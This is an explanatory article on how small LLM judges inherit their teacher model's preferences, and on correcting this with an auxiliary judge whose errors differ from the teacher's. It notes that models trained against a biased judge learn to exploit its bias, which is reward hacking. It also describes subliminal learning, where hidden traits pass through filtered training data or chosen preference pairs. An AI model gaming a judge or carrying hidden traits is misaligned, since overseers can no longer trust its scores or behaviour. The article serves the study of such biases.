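# Debiasing LLM judges with an auxiliary model that does not share the teacher's preferences

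## How one model is trained to judge from another model's verdicts

A judge model is a language model that compares or scores other models' answers. Developers use judge models to rank chatbots, pick the best of several drafts, and supply the reward when training other models. Many judge models are small, and many of these learned to judge by imitating a stronger model, called the teacher. They produce a verdict, usually with written reasons, and both can be wrong.

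A user asked for two potential topics for a persuasive essay. The first answer named two in two lines, stricter gun control laws in the United States and the benefits of a plant-based diet. The second answer instead offered two themes for classroom debate, technology in schools and limiting industrial growth in developing countries, with several paragraphs of pros and cons. A small judge model, trained on verdicts and reasons from GPT-4 (OpenAI's 2023 model), compared the answers under seven headings. It chose the second answer, crediting it with more detail, more vivid language and deeper knowledge. Under "completeness of instruction following", it wrote that the second answer kept closer to the request because it suggested two specific topics, although the first answer had also done so.

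Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, present this case as a failure. The pair comes from OffsetBias, a test set for biased judges. In the part they use, GPT-4 wrote all the worse answers, under instructions designed to lead it off topic or into error. The worse answer here strays only slightly, since a student could turn either debate theme into an essay. Still, the judge rewarded its richness and missed that it had drifted from the question. Liu and colleagues attribute this habit to the GPT-4 training data, and the next section covers the evidence for that claim.

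### Why people train small judges

The first reason for training a small open model as a judge was to save money. *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) estimates that having GPT-4 evaluate four model variants at four sizes on 1,000 test items costs over $2,000. Another reason was control, since a provider can change the model behind its interface without notice, which makes earlier scores impossible to reproduce. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) adds that nobody outside the company knows what a proprietary judge was trained on, which makes its fairness hard to check. A small open model avoids most of these problems. The 7-billion-parameter judge in *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) evaluates 5,000 answer pairs in three minutes on eight A100 GPUs, and the data never leaves the user's machines.

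A judge's bias matters more now that judges are used to train other models. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) covers tasks without a checkable answer, where a judge has to supply the reward. As models trained against an ordinary judge earned more reward from it, a gold-standard judge began to give them lower scores. If a judge favours a certain kind of answer, the model in training will learn to exploit that bias.

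### The training record and what the student does with it

Each record in a judge's training set holds a question, two answers, the criteria for comparing them (sometimes with a reference answer, an example of a good reply), the teacher's written reasons and the teacher's verdict. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, a judge M is a mapping

(v, y) = M(q, r₀, r₁, e)

where q is the question, r₀ and r₁ are the two answers, e is the auxiliary material such as criteria, v is the text of the reasons, and y is the verdict, 0 or 1 according to which answer is better. In the essay case e is empty and y = 1. The teacher is Mₜ. The student judge, Mₛ, is the smaller model that learns from the teacher's records; Liu and colleagues call it a "proxy judge".

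The usual way to learn from such records is supervised fine-tuning. The trainer shows the student q, r₀, r₁ and e, and adjusts its weights so that the teacher's text becomes more probable, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The quantity to minimise is

loss = − Σₖ log Mₛ(token k of the teacher's reasons and verdict | q, r₀, r₁, e, earlier tokens)

The student's loss counts only the output, not the question or the answers. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model, this way. The training run was very small by current standards, with two passes through a set of about 3,400 records from which they had removed the ties.

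This loss does not distinguish good reasons from bad ones. The verdict is only about one token at the end of perhaps two hundred words, so training mostly teaches the student to reproduce how the teacher argues. In one test, including the reasons did not make the student more accurate. In *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a second model on the same pairs to output only verdicts, and it agreed with human raters 55.0% of the time, against 54.8% for their full judge, Auto-J. The reasons make a judge easier to inspect, but they also give the student a second way to pick up the teacher's habits.

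Judges tend to favour an answer because it comes first or second. Trainers already knew how to remove this bias at this stage. Both Li and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues added a copy of each record with the answers swapped and the verdict changed to match. This works because an answer's position is unrelated to its quality. No equally simple swap exists for authorship, which is related to quality because a strong teacher often writes the better answer.

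Some later corrections rest on a different training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced. DPO takes pairs of answers to one question, a preferred answer r⁺ and a rejected answer r⁻, and trains a model M to raise the probability of the first relative to the second. A frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model M_ref, serves as the baseline. For one pair the loss is

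loss = − log σ( β log (M(r⁺ | q) / M_ref(r⁺ | q)) − β log (M(r⁻ | q) / M_ref(r⁻ | q)) )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how tightly training holds the model to its starting point. The logarithm comes from the derivation. Rafailov and colleagues begin with the standard aim of maximising a reward while paying a penalty for straying from the reference model. The best model under that aim multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β), up to a constant that depends only on the question. Taking logarithms recovers the reward, and the constant cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. So a DPO-trained model doubles as a scorer of answers. The difference between the two log ratios, leaving out β, is the reward margin: if training makes the preferred answer eight times as probable as before and the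 rejected one half as probable, the margin is ln 8 − ln ½, or about 2.77. Without the logarithm, driving the rejected answer's probability all the way to zero could never add more than 1 to the difference. Liu and colleagues print their version of the loss without it but keep it in their formula for the margin, so the omission looks like a slip.

### Where the verdicts came from, and where they come from now

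Many early student judges learned from GPT-4. Three of the datasets built with its help used it in different ways.

| Dataset | Built by | Training pairs | Who wrote the answers | Source of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J, pairwise part | Li and colleagues | 3,436 | Various models, from public preference datasets | GPT-4, kept only where an existing human label agreed |
| JudgeLM | Zhu and colleagues | 100,000 | 11 open models, plus reference answers | GPT-4's scores for the two answers |
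| Preference Collection | Kim and colleagues | 200,000 | GPT-4 | The score GPT-4 was aiming for when it wrote each answer |

GPT-4 wrote both answers in every pair in the Preference Collection. The dataset builds on the earlier Feedback Collection, for which GPT-4 wrote five answers to each of 20,000 instructions, one for each score from 1 to 5. Pairing them gives ten comparisons per instruction. The scores determined each verdict, and GPT-4 then wrote reasons for it. A student trained on these pairs could learn to prefer GPT-4's style, but it could not learn from them that GPT-4 beats other models, because no pair includes another model's answer.

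Auto-J's verdicts passed a human check, which removes cases where GPT-4 preferred the wrong answer and humans did not. Its written reasons had no such check, and they also reflect the preferences of the people who designed the dataset. Li and colleagues wrote 332 criteria by hand for GPT-4, covering 58 kinds of task. One general criterion, "information richness", encourages examples, explanations and citations, except when the user wants a short answer. The researchers left the criteria out of the student's input because students that saw them mostly paraphrased them. The student therefore learns the criteria only from GPT-4's output, and may or may not learn the exception. Some of what looks like GPT-4's preference for detail in a student judge may come from the dataset's designers.

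Zhu and colleagues reported that their judges agreed with GPT-4, the teacher, more than 90% of the time, and compared this with a maximum of 82% agreement between humans on another benchmark. The comparison makes the judges look better than they are, because agreement with the teacher measures how well they copy it, and a perfect copy would reproduce the teacher's errors too.

Imitating a single teacher is no longer the main method for training judges. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, call reinforcement learning on the verdict the dominant approach. The judge writes its own reasons, with none supplied to copy, and then gives a verdict, which earns a reward of 1 if it matches the gold label and 0 if it does not. *J1* (2025), a Meta project by Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, turned prompts with and without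 checkable answers into judging tasks of this sort. For code, the label can be produced automatically. *JURIST* (2026) describes small judges whose reward depends on whether the program they selected passes its tests. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains judges to write and run code while judging.

Gold labels from tests or people keep a teacher model's preferences from reaching the student judge through the teacher's reasons. If the labels come from another language model, that model's preferences reach the student through the reward. A reward that only marks verdicts right or wrong also gives the judge no direct guidance on which criterion should decide. Hong and colleagues showed a model the human annotators' short explanations and had it act as its own teacher. This method scored 2 to 9 percentage points higher than reinforcement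 learning on the subjective categories they tested.

Recent work still trains judges from teacher models. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has several frontier models score each answer and uses the median as the training target, which reduces the noise in any single model's scores. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) uses a single teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to train students of 4 billion parameters. The teacher writes criteria from the question alone and scores each answer separately, without seeing which one the preference label favours. Liu and Wang keep a record only if the preferred answer scored higher. They kept 30,310 of 41,388 pairs, and their breakdown of the rejects implies that the teacher ranked about a fifth of all pairs the opposite way to the label. The filter selects records by their verdicts but doesn't change their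 text, so all the reasoning that remains still comes from one model.

### When favouring the teacher is a bias

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own answers above their real quality. Teacher preference bias is the corresponding fault in a student judge, which favours the teacher's answers beyond their real quality. Liu and colleagues state the condition for pairs in which the teacher wrote one answer and an unrelated model the other:

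P(student picks the teacher's answer) ≫ P(the teacher's answer is better)

Whether this is a bias depends on the right-hand side, because teachers are strong models and should win often. As an example, two invented test sets have 100 pairs each, and a different student judge evaluates each set.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs where the teacher's answer is better | 80 | 40 |
| Student picks the teacher's answer, rightly | 76 | 36 |
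| Student picks the teacher's answer, wrongly | 4 | 24 |
| Teacher's win rate | 80% | 60% |
| Win rate minus the teacher's true share | 0 points | +20 points |

The teacher wins far more often in set A, where the student has no net bias, than in set B, where the win rate looks modest but the student is badly biased. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a win rate alone cannot separate favouritism from better answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) handles this problem for scores by subtracting a "gold judgment" of the same answer from the judge's score. Measuring bias from either win rates or scores requires ground truth, meaning a verdict taken as correct, from human raters or a checkable answer.

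Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, use the same subtraction for self-preference and split the result into unearned credit, where the judge picks its own worse answer, and unrecognised merit, where it passes over its own better one. The bias is the first minus the second. In set B these are 24 and 4 points, so the bias is 20 points. In set A both are 4 points, so a judge can have zero net bias and still make mistakes.

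They also argue that subtraction is not enough, because a judge that failed a question is often unsure how to judge answers to it and may pick its own wrong answer more or less by chance. As a control, they replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's equally wrong answer and measure how often the judge picks that one. They define self-preference as how much more often the judge picks its own wrong answer than the other model's. When they reran four earlier studies with this control, about half of the reported results lost statistical significance.

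The same doubt applies to a student judge, except that the student did not write the teacher's answers and so cannot be favouring its own work. If it favours those answers, either it learned to do so from the teacher's verdicts, or the answers have qualities, such as length and polish, that it would have favoured without any teacher.

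## How the teacher's preference passes to the judge

Liu and colleagues varied the teacher to test whether a student judge learns to favour its teacher's answers. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker OpenAI model, judge the same questions and answers that GPT-4 had judged and give written reasons for its verdicts. They then trained one copy of Mistral-7B-Instruct on each teacher's verdicts and reasons. If the preference for GPT-4's answers came only from the answers themselves, both students should show it equally.

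### The same questions with two teachers

The researchers ran the comparison on Auto-J's pairs and again on 2,000 pairs from the Preference Collection. Two of their three tests measure agreement with people. MT-Bench has 80 prompts with human preferences between model answers, and Chatbot Arena is a site where users vote between two anonymous chatbots. The third test is the part of OffsetBias in which GPT-4 always wrote the worse answer. Each number below is the share of pairs in which the student picked the better answer.

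| Training data | Records used | Teacher | MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena | OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J | All | GPT-3.5 | 0.695 | 0.565 | 0.269 |
| Auto-J | All | GPT-4 | 0.700 | 0.583 | 0.182 |
| Auto-J | Same verdict | GPT-3.5 | 0.712 | 0.563 | 0.230 |
| Auto-J | Same verdict | GPT-4 | 0.728 | 0.590 | 0.180 |
| Preference Collection | All | GPT-3.5 | 0.681 | 0.538 | 0.314 |
| Preference Collection | All | GPT-4 | 0.734 | 0.585 | 0.253 |
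| Preference Collection | Same verdict | GPT-3.5 | 0.696 | 0.533 | 0.320 |
| Preference Collection | Same verdict | GPT-4 | 0.725 | 0.562 | 0.247 |

GPT-4's student agrees with people more often in every comparison. With all the Auto-J records, however, it leads by only 0.5 and 1.8 percentage points. These leads could easily be chance, because the human-labelled tests had at most 1,000 pairs each, which gives a score near 0.7 a standard error of about 1.4 points. The leads of about 5 points on the Preference Collection are less likely to be chance.

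On OffsetBias the order reverses, and GPT-4's student scores lower than the other teacher's: 0.182 against 0.269 on Auto-J, and 0.253 against 0.314 on the Preference Collection. So GPT-4 seems to be the better teacher in general but the worse one when the bad answer is its own. Teacher preference bias would produce this pattern, although a low score can also mean that the student missed the planted fault, as a later section discusses.

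All of these OffsetBias scores are far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, and the teacher accounts for only part of that gap. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.322 before any training as a judge, so it already picked GPT-4's bad answer about two times in three. Training on GPT-4's Auto-J records lowered its score by another 14 points, while training on GPT-3.5's lowered it by 5. Only the difference between these drops, about 9 points, depends on which model was the teacher.

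### Holding the verdicts fixed

A teacher's preference could reach the student through the verdicts, the written reasons or both. To isolate the effect of the reasons, Liu and colleagues kept only the records where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict. The two students' training data then differed only in the text of the reasons.

GPT-4's student still did worse on OffsetBias, by 5 points with Auto-J and 7 with the Preference Collection. This is the study's best evidence that the reasons alone can pass on a preference.

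Liu and colleagues also conclude that the verdicts contribute, because the gap is smaller when only the reasons differ, but this is true of only one of the two datasets. As a percentage of the GPT-3.5 student's score, the gap shrinks from 32.3% to 21.7% on Auto-J but grows from 19.4% to 22.8% on the Preference Collection. Even on Auto-J, removing the disputed verdicts barely changed the score of GPT-4's student, which went from 0.182 to 0.180. The gap shrank because GPT-3.5's student got worse, falling from 0.269 to 0.230.

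The way Auto-J was built probably explains this. All its GPT-4 verdicts matched a human label, so whenever the two teachers disagreed, GPT-3.5 also disagreed with the human. The filter therefore improved GPT-3.5's data and left GPT-4's verdicts about as good as before. Trained on the better verdicts, GPT-3.5's student moved closer to GPT-4's student on OffsetBias, but not on the two tests of agreement with people.

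Another reason the Preference Collection is a poor test of the verdicts is that its pairs never compare GPT-4 with another model. Measuring how much bias the verdicts carry would require unchecked GPT-4 verdicts on pairs that compare GPT-4's answers with those of other models, and neither dataset provides them. Liu and colleagues also report a single score for each student, with no repeated runs, so shifts of two or three points may be noise.

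### What the reasons reward

Liu and colleagues print one of GPT-4's training records from Auto-J. A user wanted a fact-check of a short answer about how long the Earth would take to return to its state before humans. The answer made two claims. The first response marked one as correct and the other as mostly correct, with a brief explanation for each. The second response quoted the second claim twice and gave it two different ratings, "not quite correct" and "could not tell". Between the two ratings, it added that climate change is irreversible but life could recover over millions of years.

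GPT-4 preferred the second response, largely because of that remark. It counted the remark under information richness, accuracy, depth of analysis and citation, although the response cited no source. It gave the response another point for clarity because the explanation was more comprehensive. Its evaluation omitted the contradictory ratings.

The student judge's reasons in the essay case from the previous section have the same fault. It credited the longer answer's pros and cons three times, as additional information, as clarity and as relevance. In both cases, the model counts one piece of extra material as several advantages and gives little weight to whether the answer did what the user asked.

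Auto-J keeps only records in which GPT-4's verdict agrees with a human label, so the verdict in the fact-check case had already passed that check. Checking verdicts therefore doesn't catch this kind of problem. The record doesn't identify who wrote either response, so it is evidence of a preference for added detail, not for GPT-4 itself. The student ends up favouring GPT-4 because GPT-4's answers tend to be detailed. Two examples chosen by the researchers can't establish how common the pattern is, and some of the preference may come from Auto-J's criteria rather than from GPT-4.

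### Preference leakage

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the one behind Auto-J, also shows a model's preferences persisting through training data, but the roles are different. Small models write the answers, and large off-the-shelf models judge them without further training. The paper tests whether a judge favours a small model that learned to write from the judge's own text.

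GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. The three large models then judged pairs of the trained models on two question sets, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. The researchers used versions of Mistral and Qwen without instruction tuning because that stage may include text from other models. Liu and colleagues used an instruction-tuned Mistral, and its initial tendency to favor GPT-4's bad answers may partly come from such text.

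For two large models i and j, let WR(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the small model trained on i's answers. The preference leakage score is

PLS(i, j) = ½ × [ (WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)) / AVG(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)) / AVG(j, i) ]

with AVG(i, j) = (WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)) / 2

In one AlpacaEval comparison, GPT-4o gave the Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers a win rate of 55.1%, and Gemini gave the same model 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above their average of 45.95%. For the rival trained on Gemini's answers, Gemini gave 63.2% and GPT-4o gave 44.9%, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above the average of 54.05%. The score is the mean of these two percentages, 18.4%. When the small models are about equally good and there are no ties, the score is close to the gap between the two judges' win rates for the same model, here 18.3 points.

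The researchers then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training text, using Mistral and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had itself trained on the judge's answers, same prompts reused | 19.3% |
| Writer had itself trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
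| Same family, same series (GPT-4 Turbo judging for GPT-4o, for example) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (GPT-3.5 Turbo judging for GPT-4o, for example) | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, a Mistral model trained on the judge's answers wrote the training text for another Mistral model, and the judge still favoured the second model almost as strongly. The low score in the last row suggests that GPT-3.5 shares few of GPT-4's preferences, even though the same company made both, which supports using it as a comparison in the two-teacher experiment.

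The score also varied with the training method. It was 23.6% with supervised fine-tuning, 5.2% with DPO, and −2.7% when the small model was only shown a few examples in its prompt. Li and colleagues suggest that training on pairs reduces memorisation. But their DPO models never trained on the large model's answers. They learned first from human-written answers and then from the large model's verdicts on pairs of other answers, so the experiment changed the training data as well as the method. Much more of the preference passed through the large model's answers than through its verdicts, which is consistent with the same-verdict result.

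Leakage also grew steadily as the large model's text made up more of the training data, and there was no clear threshold below which it disappeared. It was weakest on mathematics and stronger on writing and programming.

The score compares two judges with each other, not with the truth, so a high value could come from one biased judge and one fair one. Among the original three judges, every pair with a high score included Gemini. The pair without it, GPT-4o and Llama, scored −0.1% with Mistral and 1.7% with Qwen. A comparison with human raters on 100 questions also suggested that Gemini was the most biased of the three and Llama the least. So leakage isn't inevitable, and some models seem to have more distinctive habits to pass on. A separate test used human labels on pairs involving small models related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna and Alpaca. GPT-4's rate of wrongly choosing the related model's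 answer was 17.8 percentage points higher than its rate of wrongly rejecting it.

The judges apparently can't recognise answers from the models they favour. Li and colleagues asked each judge whether an answer came from a model trained on its output. Accuracy ranged from 41.0% to 53.2% on single answers and from 29.8% to 52.0% on pairs, where guessing would get 50%. BERT, a small text classifier, identified which of the three large models had supplied the training text with 82.4% accuracy, against 33% for guessing, so the answers do contain features that identify their source. Stripping out style and format lowers the high leakage scores, as the section on rewriting describes, so the judges probably respond to these features without being able to identify the source. If so, telling a judge to ignore answers from related models would do little.

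None of this directly shows that a trained judge inherits its teacher's preferences. The paper's definition of relatedness includes a judge trained on text from the model that taught the answer-writer, which is roughly the position of a Mistral judge taught by GPT-4. But its inheritance experiments only test writers descended from the judge. They make it more plausible that preferences pass through text, while the two-teacher experiment remains the direct evidence about judges.

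### Hidden signals and the shared base model

A preference for detail is visible in the written reasons, so someone could edit it out. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a kind of transfer, called subliminal learning, that editing might not stop. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. A prompt tells the teacher that it loves owls, and the teacher then continues lists of numbers. The researchers discard anything that isn't a number in the right format and train a student on the rest. The student often starts naming the owl as its favourite animal, although this training data contains only numbers.

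In the original experiments, this worked when the teacher and the student started from the same base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the theory behind that condition. Under suitable assumptions, training on the teacher's output moves a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave the teacher the trait. On an input x, their outputs differ by about J(x)Δ, where the matrix J(x) contains the rate at which each output changes with each weight. If training minimises the squared difference, a small gradient step moves the student in the direction J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ. The dot product of this step with Δ is ‖J(x)Δ‖², which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher's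 weights, or at worst not away from them, even when x has nothing to do with the trait. If the student starts from different weights, Δ no longer describes the difference between the models, and the argument fails.

GPT-4 and Mistral-7B do not share a base model, which was the original condition for a preference to pass from teacher to student. Later work found that preferences can transfer without a shared base model, but usually much more weakly. Tang and colleagues trained many small student models on numbers to pass on an animal preference, and counted a success when a student showed a stronger preference than every control.

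| Teacher and student | Runs that succeeded | Median rise in the animal's probability among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, two different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often needed long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why transfer between different models is weak. It describes the trait as a direction in the model's internal activity, and the part of that direction that affects unrelated text is largely specific to one model.

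A judge's verdicts can also pass on hidden traits, at least in a favourable set-up. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral copy of Qwen 2.5 7B write five number lists for each prompt. The judge was a second copy, told in its prompt that it loved a certain animal. They measured how much this prompt raised the judge's probability of each list, then labelled the list with the largest rise as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected. They trained one student on these pairs with DPO and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped. The first student leaned more towards the target animal than the second on 82% of questions for cats and 96% for lions, but only 52% for pandas.

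The researchers read that judge's probabilities directly, so it never stated a verdict. When the prompted judge had to state a choice between two lists, as judges ordinarily do, the same figures were 0%, 12% and 34%, so the effect disappeared or reversed. Judges trained to have a bias gave mixed results. The verdicts in a dataset like Auto-J resemble these stated choices, where the effect was weaker.

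Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested judges that supply the reward in reinforcement learning. The student wrote made-up words or numbers, and a judge prompted or trained to like a certain animal scored them. When the judge was built on the student's own base model, the preference passed to the student in 17 of 46 valid variants at a 5% false-discovery rate. When the judge came from another model family, no variant met that criterion. This judge's scores still reflected its preferred animal, but it gave high scores to different strings, and rewarding those did not reliably push the student towards that animal. Larger judges failed in the same way, including one from the student's own model family, so belonging to the same family is not enough for the preference to pass.

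Training details also affect hidden transfer. Liu and colleagues trained their judges with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small set of additional ones, with the number set by its "rank". In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that the effect depends entirely on LoRA, because it was strongest at middling ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues showed that the peak at middling ranks came from using the same learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest. After training on 25,800 number lists, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, against 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 lists, the fully trained student also acquired a strong preference. Hidden transfer therefore doesn't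 require LoRA, but LoRA makes it easier, and using only a few thousand training records doesn't protect a judge trained this way.

Some experiments with ordinary language instead of numbers found stronger results across model families. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which unrelated models picked up a teacher's preference from its filtered answers to everyday instructions. Follow-up work attributed this to faint traces in the text that people and judge models could often spot. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, instead selected pairs from existing preference data to produce a chosen effect, and the same selection worked on models with different architectures. Nobody selected Auto-J's records for such a purpose, but GPT-4's reasons are also ordinary language, and the traces in them are more obvious.

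For GPT-4 and Mistral, a hidden signal is probably a minor factor at most. The reasons contain explicit praise for detail and depth, so a student that learns to reproduce them can pick up the preference without a hidden signal. This helps any remedy that edits the text, because most of what it has to remove is readable. The concern is greater when the teacher and the student judge share a base model, as in the method of Hong and colleagues, where a model acts as its own teacher. A preference could then remain in reasons that show no visible sign of it.

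## Choosing a model whose errors differ from the teacher's

Liu and colleagues' correction method, AGDe-Judge, uses an auxiliary model to independently judge each pair the teacher has judged. The pairs on which the two models agree form the consensus set, and the method relies on those verdicts more than on the teacher's alone. This works only if the auxiliary model tends to be right where the teacher is wrong, because checking for agreement doesn't remove mistakes that both models make.

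A teacher that favours its own answers errs mostly on losing pairs, where its answer is truly worse, rather than on winning pairs, where its answer is better. Suppose the teacher misjudges a share a of the losing pairs and the auxiliary model misjudges a share b. The auxiliary model must be competent, meaning that b is below one half, and its errors must be close to independent of the teacher's, given the truth. Both models should then be wrong together on a share of the losing pairs close to a × b, and the same should hold for the winning pairs with their own error rates.

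When both conditions hold, the share of wrong labels among the losing pairs that survive the check is

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

Keeping only the verdicts on which both models agree multiplies the odds of a wrong label on a losing pair by b/(1 − b), where b is the auxiliary model's error rate on those pairs. An auxiliary model that guesses has b = ½, so the factor is 1 and the check doesn't help. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to b. If losing and winning pairs are equally common, a model that is right 70% of the time could be wrong on 55% of the losing pairs and only 5% of the winning ones. If the teacher is wrong on 40% of losing pairs, the check would raise the share of wrong labels among the losing pairs that remain to 45%.

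### What agreement removes

Suppose a teacher judges 1,000 pairs that each include its own answer, which is the better one in half of them. The teacher errs on 40% of the pairs its answer should lose and 5% of those it should win, so it labels 200 + 475 = 675 pairs as wins for its own answer. The true number is 500, so the teacher overstates its win rate by 17.5 percentage points. The auxiliary model errs on 30% of both groups, so it labels 150 + 350 = 500 pairs as wins for the teacher's answer, which matches the true number.

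If the errors are independent, both models are wrong on 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of the losing pairs and both are right on 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%. The trainer keeps 270 losing pairs, of which 60 have the wrong label, so the label error falls from 40% to 22%. On the winning pairs, both are wrong on 1.5% and both are right on 66.5%, so the trainer keeps 340 pairs, of which 7.5 on average have the wrong label. The excess is (60 − 7.5) / 610, or 8.6 points, about half its previous value.

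Now let the errors on the losing pairs correlate at 0.5. For two yes-or-no quantities the correlation, usually written φ, is

φ = (P(both wrong) − ab) / √( a(1 − a) · b(1 − b) )

Since √(0.24 × 0.21) = 0.224, a correlation of 0.5 adds 11.2 points to the share of pairs on which both models are wrong, raising it to 23.2%, and the same amount to the share on which both are right, raising it to 53.2%. The trainer keeps 382 losing pairs, 116 of them with the wrong label, for a label error of 30%. The excess is (116 − 7.5) / 722, or 15 points.

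| Correlation on losing pairs | Pairs kept | Label error on losing pairs | Teacher wins by label | True teacher wins | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 1,000 | 40% | 67.5% | 50.0% | 17.5 points |
| 0 | 610 | 22% | 64.3% | 55.7% | 8.6 points |
| 0.5 | 722 | 30% | 62.1% | 47.1% | 15.0 points |
| 0.8 | 790 | 33% | 61.1% | 43.0% | 18.0 points |

At a correlation of 0.8, the highest these error rates allow, the auxiliary model is wrong on a losing pair only when the teacher is wrong too. The check then slightly increases the excess. It still removes some of the errors the teacher makes in its own favour, but it also removes most of the errors the teacher makes against itself, which had been cancelling part of the excess.

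Without the true labels, a trainer could easily pick the wrong auxiliary model here. As the correlation rises, the consensus set grows and its labels favour the teacher less often. Both changes look like improvements, but they occur because different pairs survive the check. With independent errors, the check discards 46% of the pairs the teacher should lose and 32% of those it should win, so the remaining data lean towards pairs it should win. With correlated errors, more of the pairs it should lose survive, many with the wrong label. A correlation computed over all the pairs can also mislead, since it would be only 0.29 in the 0.5 row.

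GPT-4's measured error rates are worse than those in the example. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared GPT-4's verdicts with human votes from Chatbot Arena on pairs that included one of its own answers. GPT-4 agreed with the voter on 94.5% of the 1,960 pairs where the voter preferred its answer, but on only 42.5% of the 278 where the voter preferred the other answer. An independent auxiliary model that errs on 30% of the pairs GPT-4 lost would cut the label error from 57.5% to 37%. The 57.5% may be too high, because it treats every vote as correct. If voters chose wrongly on 5% of the pairs that GPT-4 should have won, those mistakes would account for about 100 of the 278.

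### Different makers, similar mistakes

Models from different companies share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) studied more than 350 models, mainly through their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, though the two have no publicly stated connection.

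Agreeing on errors more often than random choice would predict is weak evidence that two models are similar, since some wrong options mislead all models. The researchers' regression is more useful for choosing an auxiliary model. On Helm, coming from the same company added 2.2 percentage points to two models' agreement on errors. Raising one model's accuracy by a standard deviation added about 5.5 points, with a further increase when both models were accurate. Shared origins mattered more on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where the same company added 6.6 points and the same base architecture 7.6, compared with about 1.4 for accuracy. Choosing a model from a different company therefore helps, but two strong models can still make very similar mistakes.

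These figures don't apply directly to judging. A pairwise judge can give only one wrong verdict, so two judges that are both wrong always agree. For a consensus set, the relevant quantity is how often they are wrong on the same pairs, which φ measures.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured φ for nine models from seven companies. The average was 0.44 on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers, and 0.39 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human labels per item. The three most correlated pairs on the second test each combined models from different companies: Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), GPT-4o with Claude (0.59), and Mistral Large 3 with DeepSeek-V3 (0.56). A value of 0.5 in the worked example is therefore realistic if errors on losing pairs correlate about as much as errors in general.

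Kohli converts the average correlation into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average φ)

where k is the number of judges. The nine judges were worth about two votes. By the same formula, a teacher and one auxiliary model with a correlation of 0.44 are worth 1.4. When all nine judges agreed on the sentence test they were still wrong on 9.1% of items, where independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46, which is unwelcome news for judges that write out their reasons.

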